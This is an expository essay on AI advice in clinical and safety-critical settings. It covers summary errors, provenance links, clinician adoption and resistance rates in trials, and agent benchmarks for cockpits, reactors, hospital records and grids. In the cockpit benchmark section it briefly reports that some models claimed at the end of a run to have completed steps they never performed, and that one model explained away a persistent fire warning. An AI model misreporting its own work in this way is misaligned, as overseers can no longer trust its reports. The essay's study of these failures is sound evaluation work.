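When clinicians edit an AI draft before signing it, the errors that matter are the ones they leave in. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) looked for these errors at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. For each of 100 admissions from December 2023, they obtained two summaries of the patient's stay, one by the patient's own physicians and one by a tool that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents (doctors in training) had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing which one was AI-generated. Senior doctors, who also didn't know the source, then made 200 pairwise comparisons of the edited versions.

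The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Small and colleagues took this as a sign that the AI text was better to begin with, and the senior doctors did find it more complete. But the senior doctors also looked for "confabulations", which here meant both invented and mistaken statements. The physician-drafted version was freer of them in 26% of comparisons and the AI-drafted version in 9.5%, with no difference in the rest. In 43 of the 52 comparisons that favoured the physician-drafted version, the senior doctor called it only slightly better.

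So the residents edited the AI text less and left more errors in it. A hospital should be wary of judging its advisor by how much reviewers edit its drafts, because a reviewer who trusts a fluent draft will change little whether it is right or wrong.

In an interview for Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, Small blamed automation bias, saying that AI can convince clinicians that what it shows them is correct. That may be so, but there are other explanations. Subramanian and Rosner (2025) point out in their commentary on the study, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have been too short to spot subtle errors. The physicians' text also had an advantage because its writers had treated the patient.

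The senior doctors rated only the edited versions. Without a count of the errors in the original drafts, nobody can calculate what share the residents caught, and the residual error depends on this catch rate.

Some of the errors arose because GPT-4 could not take in a whole admission at once, a limit that newer models avoid. The tool therefore summarised each note, merged these into daily summaries and then listed what had changed from day to day. Small and colleagues report that these summaries of summaries often put events in the wrong order.

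### Invented, wrong and omitted information

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) separated three kinds of error. A hallucination is information that the source does not contain, an inaccuracy contradicts information in the source, and an omission leaves out something relevant.

Williams and colleagues had the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo summarise the notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, and emergency doctors checked the summaries for errors.

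| Summaries with at least one error of this kind | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented information | 64% | 42% |
| Wrong information | 36% | 10% |
| Omitted information | 50% | 47% |

These models are more than three years old, and the rates are only of historical interest. The fabrication rate was also inflated because software had redacted parts of the notes to protect privacy. Fifteen of GPT-4's 48 fabrications filled in a redacted passage.

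Going from the weaker model to the stronger one cut the share of summaries with wrong information by almost three-quarters but hardly changed the share with omissions. One reason may be that a summary has to leave most things out, and deciding what matters takes clinical judgement as well as accuracy.

GPT-4's errors were mostly minor, averaging 0.57 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7. Three scored 4 or more, meaning they could have caused permanent harm. In one, GPT-4 invented a probable stroke to fill a blacked-out passage, when the patient had a migraine. In the other two, it left a stroke alert raised by staff out of one summary and a patient's measured eye pressure out of another.

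Later studies disagree about how AI and doctors compare on omissions. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared AI and physician summaries of 100 hospital stays, also in San Francisco. Reviewers rated them about equal overall. According to the trade outlet Healthcare Innovation, the AI versions had more omissions and inaccuracies, but physicians were just as likely to include statements with no source in the notes. Some of the physicians' unsourced statements may have been true, since a physician can know things that nobody has written down, while a model that works only from the record cannot.

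In *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT for the Summarization of Patient Medical Histories*, a small pilot study, residents' summaries were also more complete than the AI's. Shemtob and colleagues found the opposite in general practice, perhaps because their records held only ten consultations each. Newer tools still omit information. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, an evaluation at a Dutch hospital, 20 AI summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and half of these lacked the course of the illness. Missing details were also the main concern in a ward pilot at Stanford, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

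### What provenance links can expose

After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original note. How much the links help depends on the kind of error. Suppose again that last night's blood test showed that the woman on the morphine pump has failing kidneys.

| Error | What the summary tells the nurse | What the nurse finds by following the link |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | A kidney specialist will visit today, though nobody has arranged it | No passage, or one about something else |
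| Wrong | Last night's test showed healthy kidneys | Last night's abnormal result |
| Out of date | Her kidneys are healthy | A genuine normal result from before the operation |
| Omitted | Nothing about her kidneys | No link to follow |

A link lets the nurse catch invented or wrong information by comparing a statement with its source. It doesn't reveal an omission, because there is no statement to click on. It helps only partly with out-of-date information, because it leads to a real result that supports the statement, and the nurse has to notice the date and wonder whether there is a newer result.

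Gao and colleagues checked 187 statements from Scout's answers about five patients and found six without proper support. Two of the six were true but lacked a suitable citation. The other four, about 2% of the statements, had problems that included old information that newer notes contradicted and symptoms in the wrong category. The sample was very small, and the error rate does not count omissions, which Gao and colleagues left for later work.

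Another model, GPT-4.1, also compared the same statements with the record. It flagged 17 of the 187, including all six that lacked support. The other 11 were false alarms, but a person who reviewed only the flagged statements would have found all six. If this result held up in a larger sample, checking would take much less work.

A link can also support only part of a statement. One of GPT-4's summaries in the general-practice study reported a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. The doctor had actually increased the dose because the patient was tolerating the lower one, and the blood test that would have shown any worsening had not yet been done. A reader who followed a link to check the increase would find it in the record, but might not notice that the reason was invented. Citations may also mislead readers who take their presence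 as proof and never open them.

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested links that lead to a single sentence. When a clinician clicks on a sentence in the summary, the software opens the original note beside it and highlights the best match. The software converts every sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then picks the sentence in the note whose embedding is closest to that of the summary sentence. If the similarity score is at least 0.70, the software classifies the summary sentence as verified. Parambath and colleagues chose 0.70 by reviewing examples and did not formally validate it.

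Two sentences can be similar and still contradict each other. "Her kidneys are working normally" and "her kidneys are not working normally" differ by one word, and software of this kind could well score them as a close match. A nurse who trusted the "verified" category without reading the highlighted sentence would miss the contradiction. The software also highlights only one sentence, even when the summary sentence draws on several.

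The 46 participants, who included medical students, tried the links on two invented charts. They rated the links an average of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire, and said that one click was easier than scrolling through a note. Parambath and colleagues did not measure whether the links helped participants find errors or how long checks took. Two of the three authors founded the company that makes the software, and the third owns part of it. The sessions took place between November 2023 and January 2024, more than two years before publication.

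Even so, good links probably make checks cheaper, so more checks are worthwhile under the decision rule. In the earlier example, checking whether the physiotherapist had visited took a minute, cost $1 and saved an expected 16 cents. If a link cuts the check to five seconds, it costs about 8 cents, which is less than the expected saving, so the nurse should make it.

If the summary leaves out a kidney result, no link will lead the nurse to it. A fixed line for kidney function, like the items on the Duke forms and on Verma's list, would help. If the advisor finds no result, the line stays blank and the nurse can see the gap. If it enters an old or mistaken result, the nurse at least has an entry to check. But a fixed list covers only what its writers thought of, and it might have no line for a daughter's remark, recorded in a note, that her mother once stopped breathing after a dose of morphine.

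## Clinical trials of AI advice that is sometimes wrong

A poor summary can omit a fact that a clinician needs. Advice about a diagnosis or a dose can also lead a clinician to abandon a correct answer. Trials usually report how often clinicians are right with and without the advice, but these rates do not show how often clinicians abandon a correct answer because of it.

Suppose the nurses at each of two hospitals make 1,000 decisions in total about morphine and get 800 right on their own. At the first hospital, an advisor corrects 100 errors and causes 10 new ones. At the second, a different advisor corrects 190 and causes 100. Accuracy rises from 80% to 89% at both, but ten times as many patients at the second hospital get a wrong dose because of the advice. The second advisor may be wrong more often, or the nurses there may be more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

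### Adoption and resistance

Two rates describe how the nurses respond to advice. The adoption rate is how often clinicians switch to the advice when they are wrong at first and the advice is right. The resistance rate is how often they keep their original answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. A clinician who follows all advice has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and one who ignores all advice has the reverse.

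Let *W* be the share of cases in which the clinician is wrong and the advisor right, and *R* the share in which the clinician is right and the advisor wrong. The advice then changes accuracy by

*W* × adoption − *R* × (1 − resistance)

Suppose *W* is 10% and *R* is 2%. With 70% adoption and 60% resistance, accuracy rises by 6.2 percentage points. If resistance fell to zero, so that everyone followed the wrong advice, accuracy would still rise by 5 percentage points. A trial that reported only the average change in accuracy would look successful in both cases.

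Early trials left mostly open how AI advice that is sometimes wrong affects clinicians' decisions. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) review several of these trials in *AI CONSILIUM*. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses of written cases less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations. Goh and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In their 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

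### The CORA study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their advisor, CORA, answers questions about skin disease. It searches clinical guidelines and a textbook up to three times, stopping early if it rates the results as sufficient. A language model then answers from the ten best passages and cites the ones it used.

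Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which makes 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages and judged whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. Nobody told them that CORA was wrong on some of the questions.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their adoption rate was 64.3% (110 of 171) and their resistance rate was 64.6% (31 of 48). Readers can also use the published counts to separate the decisions by whether CORA was right.

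| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before | Physician right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians became considerably less accurate. If every wrong answer counts as consequential, the residual error was 61 of 736 decisions, or 8.3%. Physicians changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones, 17 of them after CORA gave wrong advice. In the other six cases, CORA's advice had also been correct.

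The citations made a large difference to what physicians did when they and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who thought a citation supported a wrong answer gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues attribute this to passages that are on the right topic but do not establish the answer. A passage about the right disease and drug can look like proof even if it lacks the fact that decides the question. The provenance links proposed for record summaries could mislead readers in the same way.

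The groups are small, so the 95% confidence intervals for resistance are wide, at 17% to 53% with a supportive citation and 79% to 100% without one. The intervals do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true gap could be much smaller than 57 points. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch answers. A proper test would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, and no passages.

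Two other features of the study probably make CORA look better than it is. The physicians did not review the questions a second time without CORA, and some would have corrected themselves anyway. The questions also came only from the 45% for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient.

When the physicians disagreed with CORA and saw a supportive citation, CORA was right 121 times out of 144, so switching to its answer was reasonable rather than gullible. Following CORA every time would have made them right in 87.5% of decisions, more than they achieved. They would have gained 67 correct decisions and lost the 31 in which they resisted a wrong answer. Someone who cares only about average accuracy would therefore tell physicians to stop using their own judgement. That conclusion is sounder for an examination question, where CORA has all the facts the physician has, than for a ward,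 where the physician can also look at the patient.

Chanda and colleagues cite a trial in which flawed suggestions from a language model made physicians less accurate even though they had received AI-literacy training. This result does not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. In Skitka's flight simulator, students without training on automation bias did worse than students who had it.

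### Which opinion comes first

CORA's physicians committed to an answer before they saw any advice. This avoids anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one meets, but a clinician who has already committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. Advice can also come first, in which case the clinician may anchor on it.

In a 2026 randomised trial, Everett and colleagues compared showing physicians the AI's opinion before and after they formed their own. According to Bokov and colleagues, physicians made better diagnoses with AI in either order than with conventional resources, but working together again showed no automatic advantage over the AI alone. Either order can therefore improve average accuracy. A hospital that wants to know its resistance rate still has a reason to have the clinician judge first, because without a record of that judgement it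 cannot tell whether the advice changed a right answer.

People who commit to an estimate before seeing the advice can still move towards it afterwards. Researchers measure this movement with the "weight of advice", which is the distance a person moves divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5.

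A compromise like that can be harmful. One common method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells to give a reliable result. If the true figure is 20%, the pathologist's first estimate was correctly below that threshold, but the compromise moved it above, even though the pathologist did not accept the AI's number.

### Two pathology studies with very different results

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this task in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25% threshold for sequencing followed the AI to the wrong side, and in 29 an expert followed it from the wrong side to the correct one. These switches did slightly more harm than good, even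 though the experts' average error shrank from about 14 percentage points to 12.

For half the images, the experts had only ten seconds. They followed the AI into error equally often with and without the time limit, 19 times in 280, but their errors were larger with it, averaging 28 points instead of 19. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, report a much lower rate of doctors being misled by AI errors. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without an AI's prediction, four weeks apart and in random order. Accuracy was 91.7% with the AI and 83.2% without it. Pathologists were right without the AI but wrong with it, because they matched its error, in only 12 of 5,264 pairs of diagnoses (0.2%).

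The detailed results do not support the conclusion that the lung pathologists were much better at resisting wrong advice. Their AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 observations. In those 120, the pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake 93 times and was correct 26 times. Even if all 26 had also been right without the AI, the pathologists would have kept a right answer in at most 26 of 38 cases, a resistance rate of 68%, which is about the same as for CORA.

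| Study | How often the AI was wrong | Right answers lost to wrong advice | Resistance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Highly accurate on only about half the images | 38 of 560 (6.8%) | Not reported |
| Chanda and colleagues | 92 of 736 (12.5%) | 17 of 736 (2.3%) | 64.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | 120 of 5,264 (2.3%) | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) | At most 68% |

Most of the spread probably comes from differences between the advisors, since an AI that is rarely wrong has few chances to mislead anyone. Rosbach and colleagues trained their AI on one collection of breast cancer images and also used it on others, so that it would make realistic mistakes.

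The results also depend on how often the AI and the pathologists are wrong about the same cases. In at least 81 of the 120 observations in which the lung AI was wrong, the pathologist was also wrong without it. The AI could not spoil those answers, which were already wrong, but the pathologists could not catch its mistakes either. The AI can therefore spoil few answers even when pathologists catch few of its mistakes. In this trial, the pathologists ended up right in only 22% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

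The tasks also differed. A percentage estimate can cross a cutoff without any AI influence, for example by changing from 24% to 26% over two weeks. Rosbach and colleagues did not have anyone repeat the task unaided, so some of their 38 cases may be ordinary variation that happened to move toward the AI's advice. Choosing between two types of lung cancer leaves less room for such variation.

A hospital should be cautious about applying the 0.2% figure to other uses of the AI. When the same lung AI predicted whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, a task outside the trial, it wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none. If pathologists rejected such errors no more often than they did in the trial, many more correct answers would be lost.

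### The Penda Health trials

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an advisor on patients who came in for care, whereas none of those studies involved treating a patient. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Clinical officers there often have no senior colleague to ask.

The advisor, AI Consult, checks the officer's work. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it runs:

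1. The officer fills in the visit record as usual. Each time the officer finishes an important field, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the drugs, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI.
2. The model compares the record with a prompt that contains Kenyan guidelines and examples, and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
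3. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer has to read and acknowledge before continuing.
4. The officer decides what to do, and may leave everything unchanged.

AI Consult can therefore read the current visit, without the patient's name. It can only interrupt the officer and has no authority over the treatment. If it misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without it, unless it has made the officer less careful.

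Penda had to find the right moment and threshold for interrupting officers. An earlier version waited for the officer to click a button, and officers used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Red alerts for gaps in the patient's history came up too often, so Penda relaxed that threshold but still gave a red alert for missing vital signs. Designers of cockpit alarms face the same trade-off, because people who get too many alerts begin to ignore them.

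### Fewer errors in the first study

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. The raters agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, so the 57% and 49% are less certain than the difference between the groups. OpenAI funded the study, and some OpenAI staff helped analyse the results.

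In the first month, officers mostly ignored the red alerts. The share of visits that ended with any part still red was 35–40%, both for officers who saw the alerts and for those whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda then introduced coaching, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and showed officers how their figures compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Officers with the tool made about 4% fewer treatment errors than the rest in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% fewer afterwards. The benefit therefore came from the tool and the coaching together.

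The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the final colour for treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. An officer who took green to mean "checked and correct" would therefore make many omission errors.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda reached only about 39% of patients.

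### No clear change in patients' health

A second trial measured patients' health more carefully. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group they were in. A panel of Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had a treatment failure, such as coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

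Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI group did slightly worse in the raw results and better in the adjusted ones, possibly because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. Neither result is good evidence that AI Consult helped or harmed patients.

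The two Penda studies are compatible because a tool can prevent many errors without a visible effect on recovery. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks whether or not the officer made a mistake. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Even if treatment errors caused every failure and AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors, failures would fall only from 20 to about 17 per 1,000 patients. Detecting a fall that small would take well over 100,000 patients.

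Serious harm was rarer. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized, and reviewers did not attribute any serious event to the tool. Those numbers are too small to show that the tool is safe in rare, dangerous cases, or to capture successes like one that an officer named Njeri described to Michigan Public (2026). She credited AI Consult with helping her catch a suspected heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

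In a sample of 2,000 visits, the panel rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often when officers had AI Consult. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a news release from NIHR Birmingham BRC, a British research centre involved in the trial, emphasises the better decisions. However, the panel judged written records, and officers could copy the tool's suggestions into them. In the specific conditions that Agweyu and colleagues examined, the tool made no clear difference to whether officers used antibiotics correctly, treated high blood pressure or referred malnourished children. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

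The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284 cases. The main problem in these clinics was therefore low adoption of good advice. The 42 cases of bad advice are too few to draw much of a conclusion about how well officers resist it.

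Coaching like that in the first study might raise adoption, and this trial deliberately had none. But coaching officers to clear their red alerts rewards them for following a wrong alert as much as for following a right one. With about 4 bad alerts in 100, that may be acceptable. Penda could avoid the problem by coaching officers on the panel's measure instead, which credits justified refusals as well as justified changes.

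## Tests of AI agents given instruments, records and controls

In the clinical trials, a person decided whether to act on the advice. In a simulation, a model can read the instruments and move the controls itself without endangering anyone. Such tests show how often the model makes mistakes when it works alone, and the better ones also check whether its actions took effect.

### A cockpit that a model can operate

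*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates the cockpits of two light aircraft, the single-engined Cessna 172S and the twin-engined Piper Seminole. The model plays the pilot monitoring, who watches the instruments and works the switches while the captain flies. The captain sends it one written message at the start and does not intervene again.

The simulation treats the contents of the cockpit in three ways:

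- The model can read, but not change, instruments such as engine speed, oil pressure and warning lights.
- It can read and change controls such as the fuel selector, the fuel pump and the ignition switches.
- It can neither read nor change certain hidden facts, such as whether the engine is running or on fire.

A hidden fact, such as whether an engine is running, changes only when the model's actions meet conditions written into the simulation. The model can't restart the engine by saying it is running. It has to put the right controls in the right positions, sometimes in a particular order, and then read the instruments to check whether that worked. At Three Mile Island, operators believed a valve was closed when it had only been commanded to close, and a model can make the same kind of mistake in the simulation.

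The safety rules come from each aircraft's handbook. Some always apply, such as the rule against setting the Seminole's speed below 56 knots, the lowest at which it is controllable on one engine. Others depend on the situation, such as the rule against opening the cabin vents until an electrical fire is out. A few require a step to be done early. If the model breaks a rule, the simulation carries out the action anyway and records the violation, but does not tell the model. Undoing the action later does not erase the violation. A run succeeds only if the model meets every goal without breaking a rule.

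### Restarting an engine

In 10 of the 73 tasks, the Cessna's engine has failed in flight and the model has to restart it.

| Part of the task | Engine restart |
|---|---|
| Readable | Engine speed, oil pressure |
| Readable and writable | Fuel and ignition controls, target airspeed |
| Hidden | Whether the engine is running |
| Safety rules | Set the best gliding speed early; leave the main electrical switches on until a landing is assured |
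| Success | Engine running, controls set as the handbook requires, no rule broken |

A run fails if the model gets the engine running but sets the gliding speed last, because an aircraft without power should be gliding efficiently while the crew works on the engine. The run also fails if the engine starts but a required control is in the wrong position.

Each model had 30 attempts at restarting the engine, three for each task. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded every time, three other models succeeded 29 times, and the weakest model succeeded once. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score across all 73 tasks but restarted the engine only 22 times, so an overall score is a poor guide to how a model will handle a particular procedure.

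### What went wrong in the cockpit

Yuan and colleagues tested 12 models in 2,628 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 72.6% of its runs and the weakest model in 12.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three attempts on 53.4% of the tasks. That figure would have been about 38% if its failures had been spread at random, so the failures were concentrated in particular tasks. This makes oversight easier, because a pilot can learn which procedures to watch.

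| How the 1,604 failed runs failed | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the critical goals but left other goals unmet | 1,068 | 66.6% |
| Missed at least one critical goal | 516 | 32.2% |
| Met every goal but broke a safety rule | 20 | 1.2% |

The success rate gives all of these the same weight, although an engine that never restarts is usually worse than a switch left in the wrong position, so it does not measure how often the aircraft would have been in danger. The rate of safety violations is a closer measure. They occurred in 11% of all runs and 2.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

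A small omission can still be serious. In one simulated electrical fire, DeepSeek V4 Pro left the standby battery armed because that is its normal position. The handbook requires it to be off, and the simulated fire could not go out until it was. The model checked the warning panel five more times, and each time it showed "ELECTRICAL FIRE". The model reasoned that the warning "might just stay lit until we reset things", opened the vents, restored the power and ended the run with the warning still on. It had the right reading but explained it away, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with the hot pipe.

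The models could often perform the steps they left out. Yuan and colleagues recorded 25 omissions by GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 22 of them the model had completed the missing step in another attempt at the same task. In some runs, other models claimed at the end to have completed a step they had never performed. A pilot should therefore check the battery switch directly instead of relying on the model's report that the battery is off.

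Other mistakes came from general knowledge that did not fit the aircraft. Yuan and colleagues examined the reasoning of four models, three of which closed the cowl flap, which lets cooling air out of the engine compartment, to cut off air to an engine fire. The correct procedure in the Seminole's handbook is to open it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 40% of the time on the 20 tasks drawn from procedures where several models made the same kind of mistake, compared with 80% on 20 other tasks that were about equally hard for weaker models. A more capable model may therefore improve least where the aircraft differs from the norm.

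The benchmark's main limit is that Yuan and colleagues gave the models neither the handbook's emergency procedures nor a tool for looking them up, so the models had to remember them. A checklist would probably prevent many of the omissions and might have kept the cowl flap open, but it would be less help to a model that dismisses a fire warning. The obvious next test is to repeat the tasks with the handbook available.

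Exam results can't replace such a test. Yuan and colleagues also gave six of the models 1,200 multiple-choice questions on aviation. Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same on the questions, but Qwen succeeded in 18.7% of its cockpit runs and DeepSeek in 46.1%.

### A reactor test loop with live sensors

The cockpit was simulated, but Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, connected a language model to real equipment, though only to give advice. Their test loop at Texas A&M University imitates the flow of heat through a small reactor, using electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel.

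The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and is now several generations old. When an operator types a question, software adds the current temperatures, pressures, flow rates and other readings, along with a forecast from a digital twin (a computer model of the equipment), and sends everything to GPT-4o as labelled text. The reply appears on the operator's dashboard. GPT-4o had no tools in this test and could not operate anything, although the design includes a way to send commands to the equipment.

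In the published example, the loop was idle and the operator asked about raising its output. GPT-4o noted that the simulated control rod was fully inserted. It recommended moving the rod to about 66% and raising the heating power to about 5.33 kilowatts, and it listed the temperature limits to watch.

Both numbers came from the digital twin, and the second was wrong. The correct heating power was 5 kilowatts. The error was harmless on this equipment, but it shows how an advisor can pass on a mistake from its source. An operator who checked the advice against the twin's forecast on the same dashboard would have found that they agreed, as the chart and radar map did aboard the Royal Majesty. Because access was read-only, the mistake remained a bad recommendation, but it could have become a setting if the command path had been in use.

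Lim and colleagues conclude that such models can be effective "digital advisors" in nuclear facilities, but one worked example, which they judged themselves and which involved no plant operators, is far too little to support that. They also report that GPT-4o's advice to the operator was to move the rod in 5% steps with 30-second pauses, but the reply they print contains only the advice to move it gradually.

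### Agents that read and write hospital records

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks based on real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The agent searches a de-identified patient record, orders drugs, tests or referrals, and writes a note. The record server stores the orders, so graders can check what the agent did.

GPT-5.5 did best of the 12 models, completing 46% of the tasks and succeeding in all three attempts on 28%. Tasks have an average of 6.7 checkpoints, and an agent gets no credit for a task unless it passes them all. An agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 46% of the tasks. Work of that quality could be a useful draft for a doctor to finish, but it isn't good enough for orders that nobody reviews.

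Failures to retrieve data made up 10% of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints, and failures to carry out an action made up 19%. The most common action failure was writing the correct order in the note but never creating it. A doctor who read the note might assume that a blood test, for example, had been ordered. If the agent had read-only access, the doctor would know that somebody still had to order the test. Write access can therefore cause omissions that would not otherwise occur, and doctors can catch them by checking the list of orders instead of the note.

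Many other results come from MedAgentBench, an earlier set of 300 tasks, which doesn't store the agent's orders. It reports success to the agent whenever the request is in a readable format. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which uses the same tasks, therefore treats the orders as proposals. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent an identical order to two addresses on the benchmark's record server. The server created the order at one address and rejected it at the other, but the benchmark would have reported success both times. A good score on MedAgentBench is therefore evidence for letting an agent propose orders, but not for letting it place them.

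Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran 50 of the tasks five times each with identical inputs. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, run at a setting that allows some randomness, placed an order in at least one run for 43 of the tasks. The orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks the model placed an order in some runs and none in others, and in 28 it changed a clinical detail such as a recorded value, a test or a dose.

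Those rates are weak evidence about stronger models, because Bellibatlu and colleagues tested only two small ones. Neither model changed the clinical content of its orders on tasks it passed every time. But inconsistency matters more when an agent has write access. A nurse who asks an advisor twice and gets two different morphine doses is warned that one may be wrong. If the agent sets the pump itself, the pump receives only one dose and the nurse gets no such warning.

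Read-only access stops an agent from placing a wrong order but not from giving a wrong answer. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) tested four models on 100 questions about patient records, each asked under five kinds of data fault, for a total of 500 answers per model in each setup. GPT-OSS, the more accurate of the two models that clearly improved with protection, answered 133 correctly without protection, 175 with instructions for handling faults and 187 with MedGuard's protections, which still left 63% wrong. The other two models showed no clear benefit from MedGuard, and the test did not establish that MedGuard works better than the instructions.

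Developers can also limit what an agent reads. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), the main tools open one patient's record at a time, and a capped, read-only database search finds what they miss. This is close to least privilege. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a link between medical devices and AI agents and proposes granting access in stages. Tests on real device networks would start with read-only access and check whether readings are still current after a lost connection. Clinicians would then try an approval process without carrying out any actions. Write access would remain separate, with stricter conditions such as verifying the result after each change.

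### Simulated power grids

*Grid-Orch* (2026) gives a language model 36 tools for studying a simulated distribution grid, including nine that manage equipment such as voltage regulators. The model's write access affects only the simulation, so an engineer can use it to test what would happen if a setting changed. A read-only assistant could not run such a test.

GridDebugAgent, described in the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), checks its own changes to a simulated grid. It reads the grid's state, makes a change, recalculates the power flows and looks for overloaded lines or voltages more than 5% from normal. It repeats this until the grid is secure or it runs out of attempts. In one example, it disconnects a line, finds that the voltage is now too high at two points, and reduces the output of the generators.

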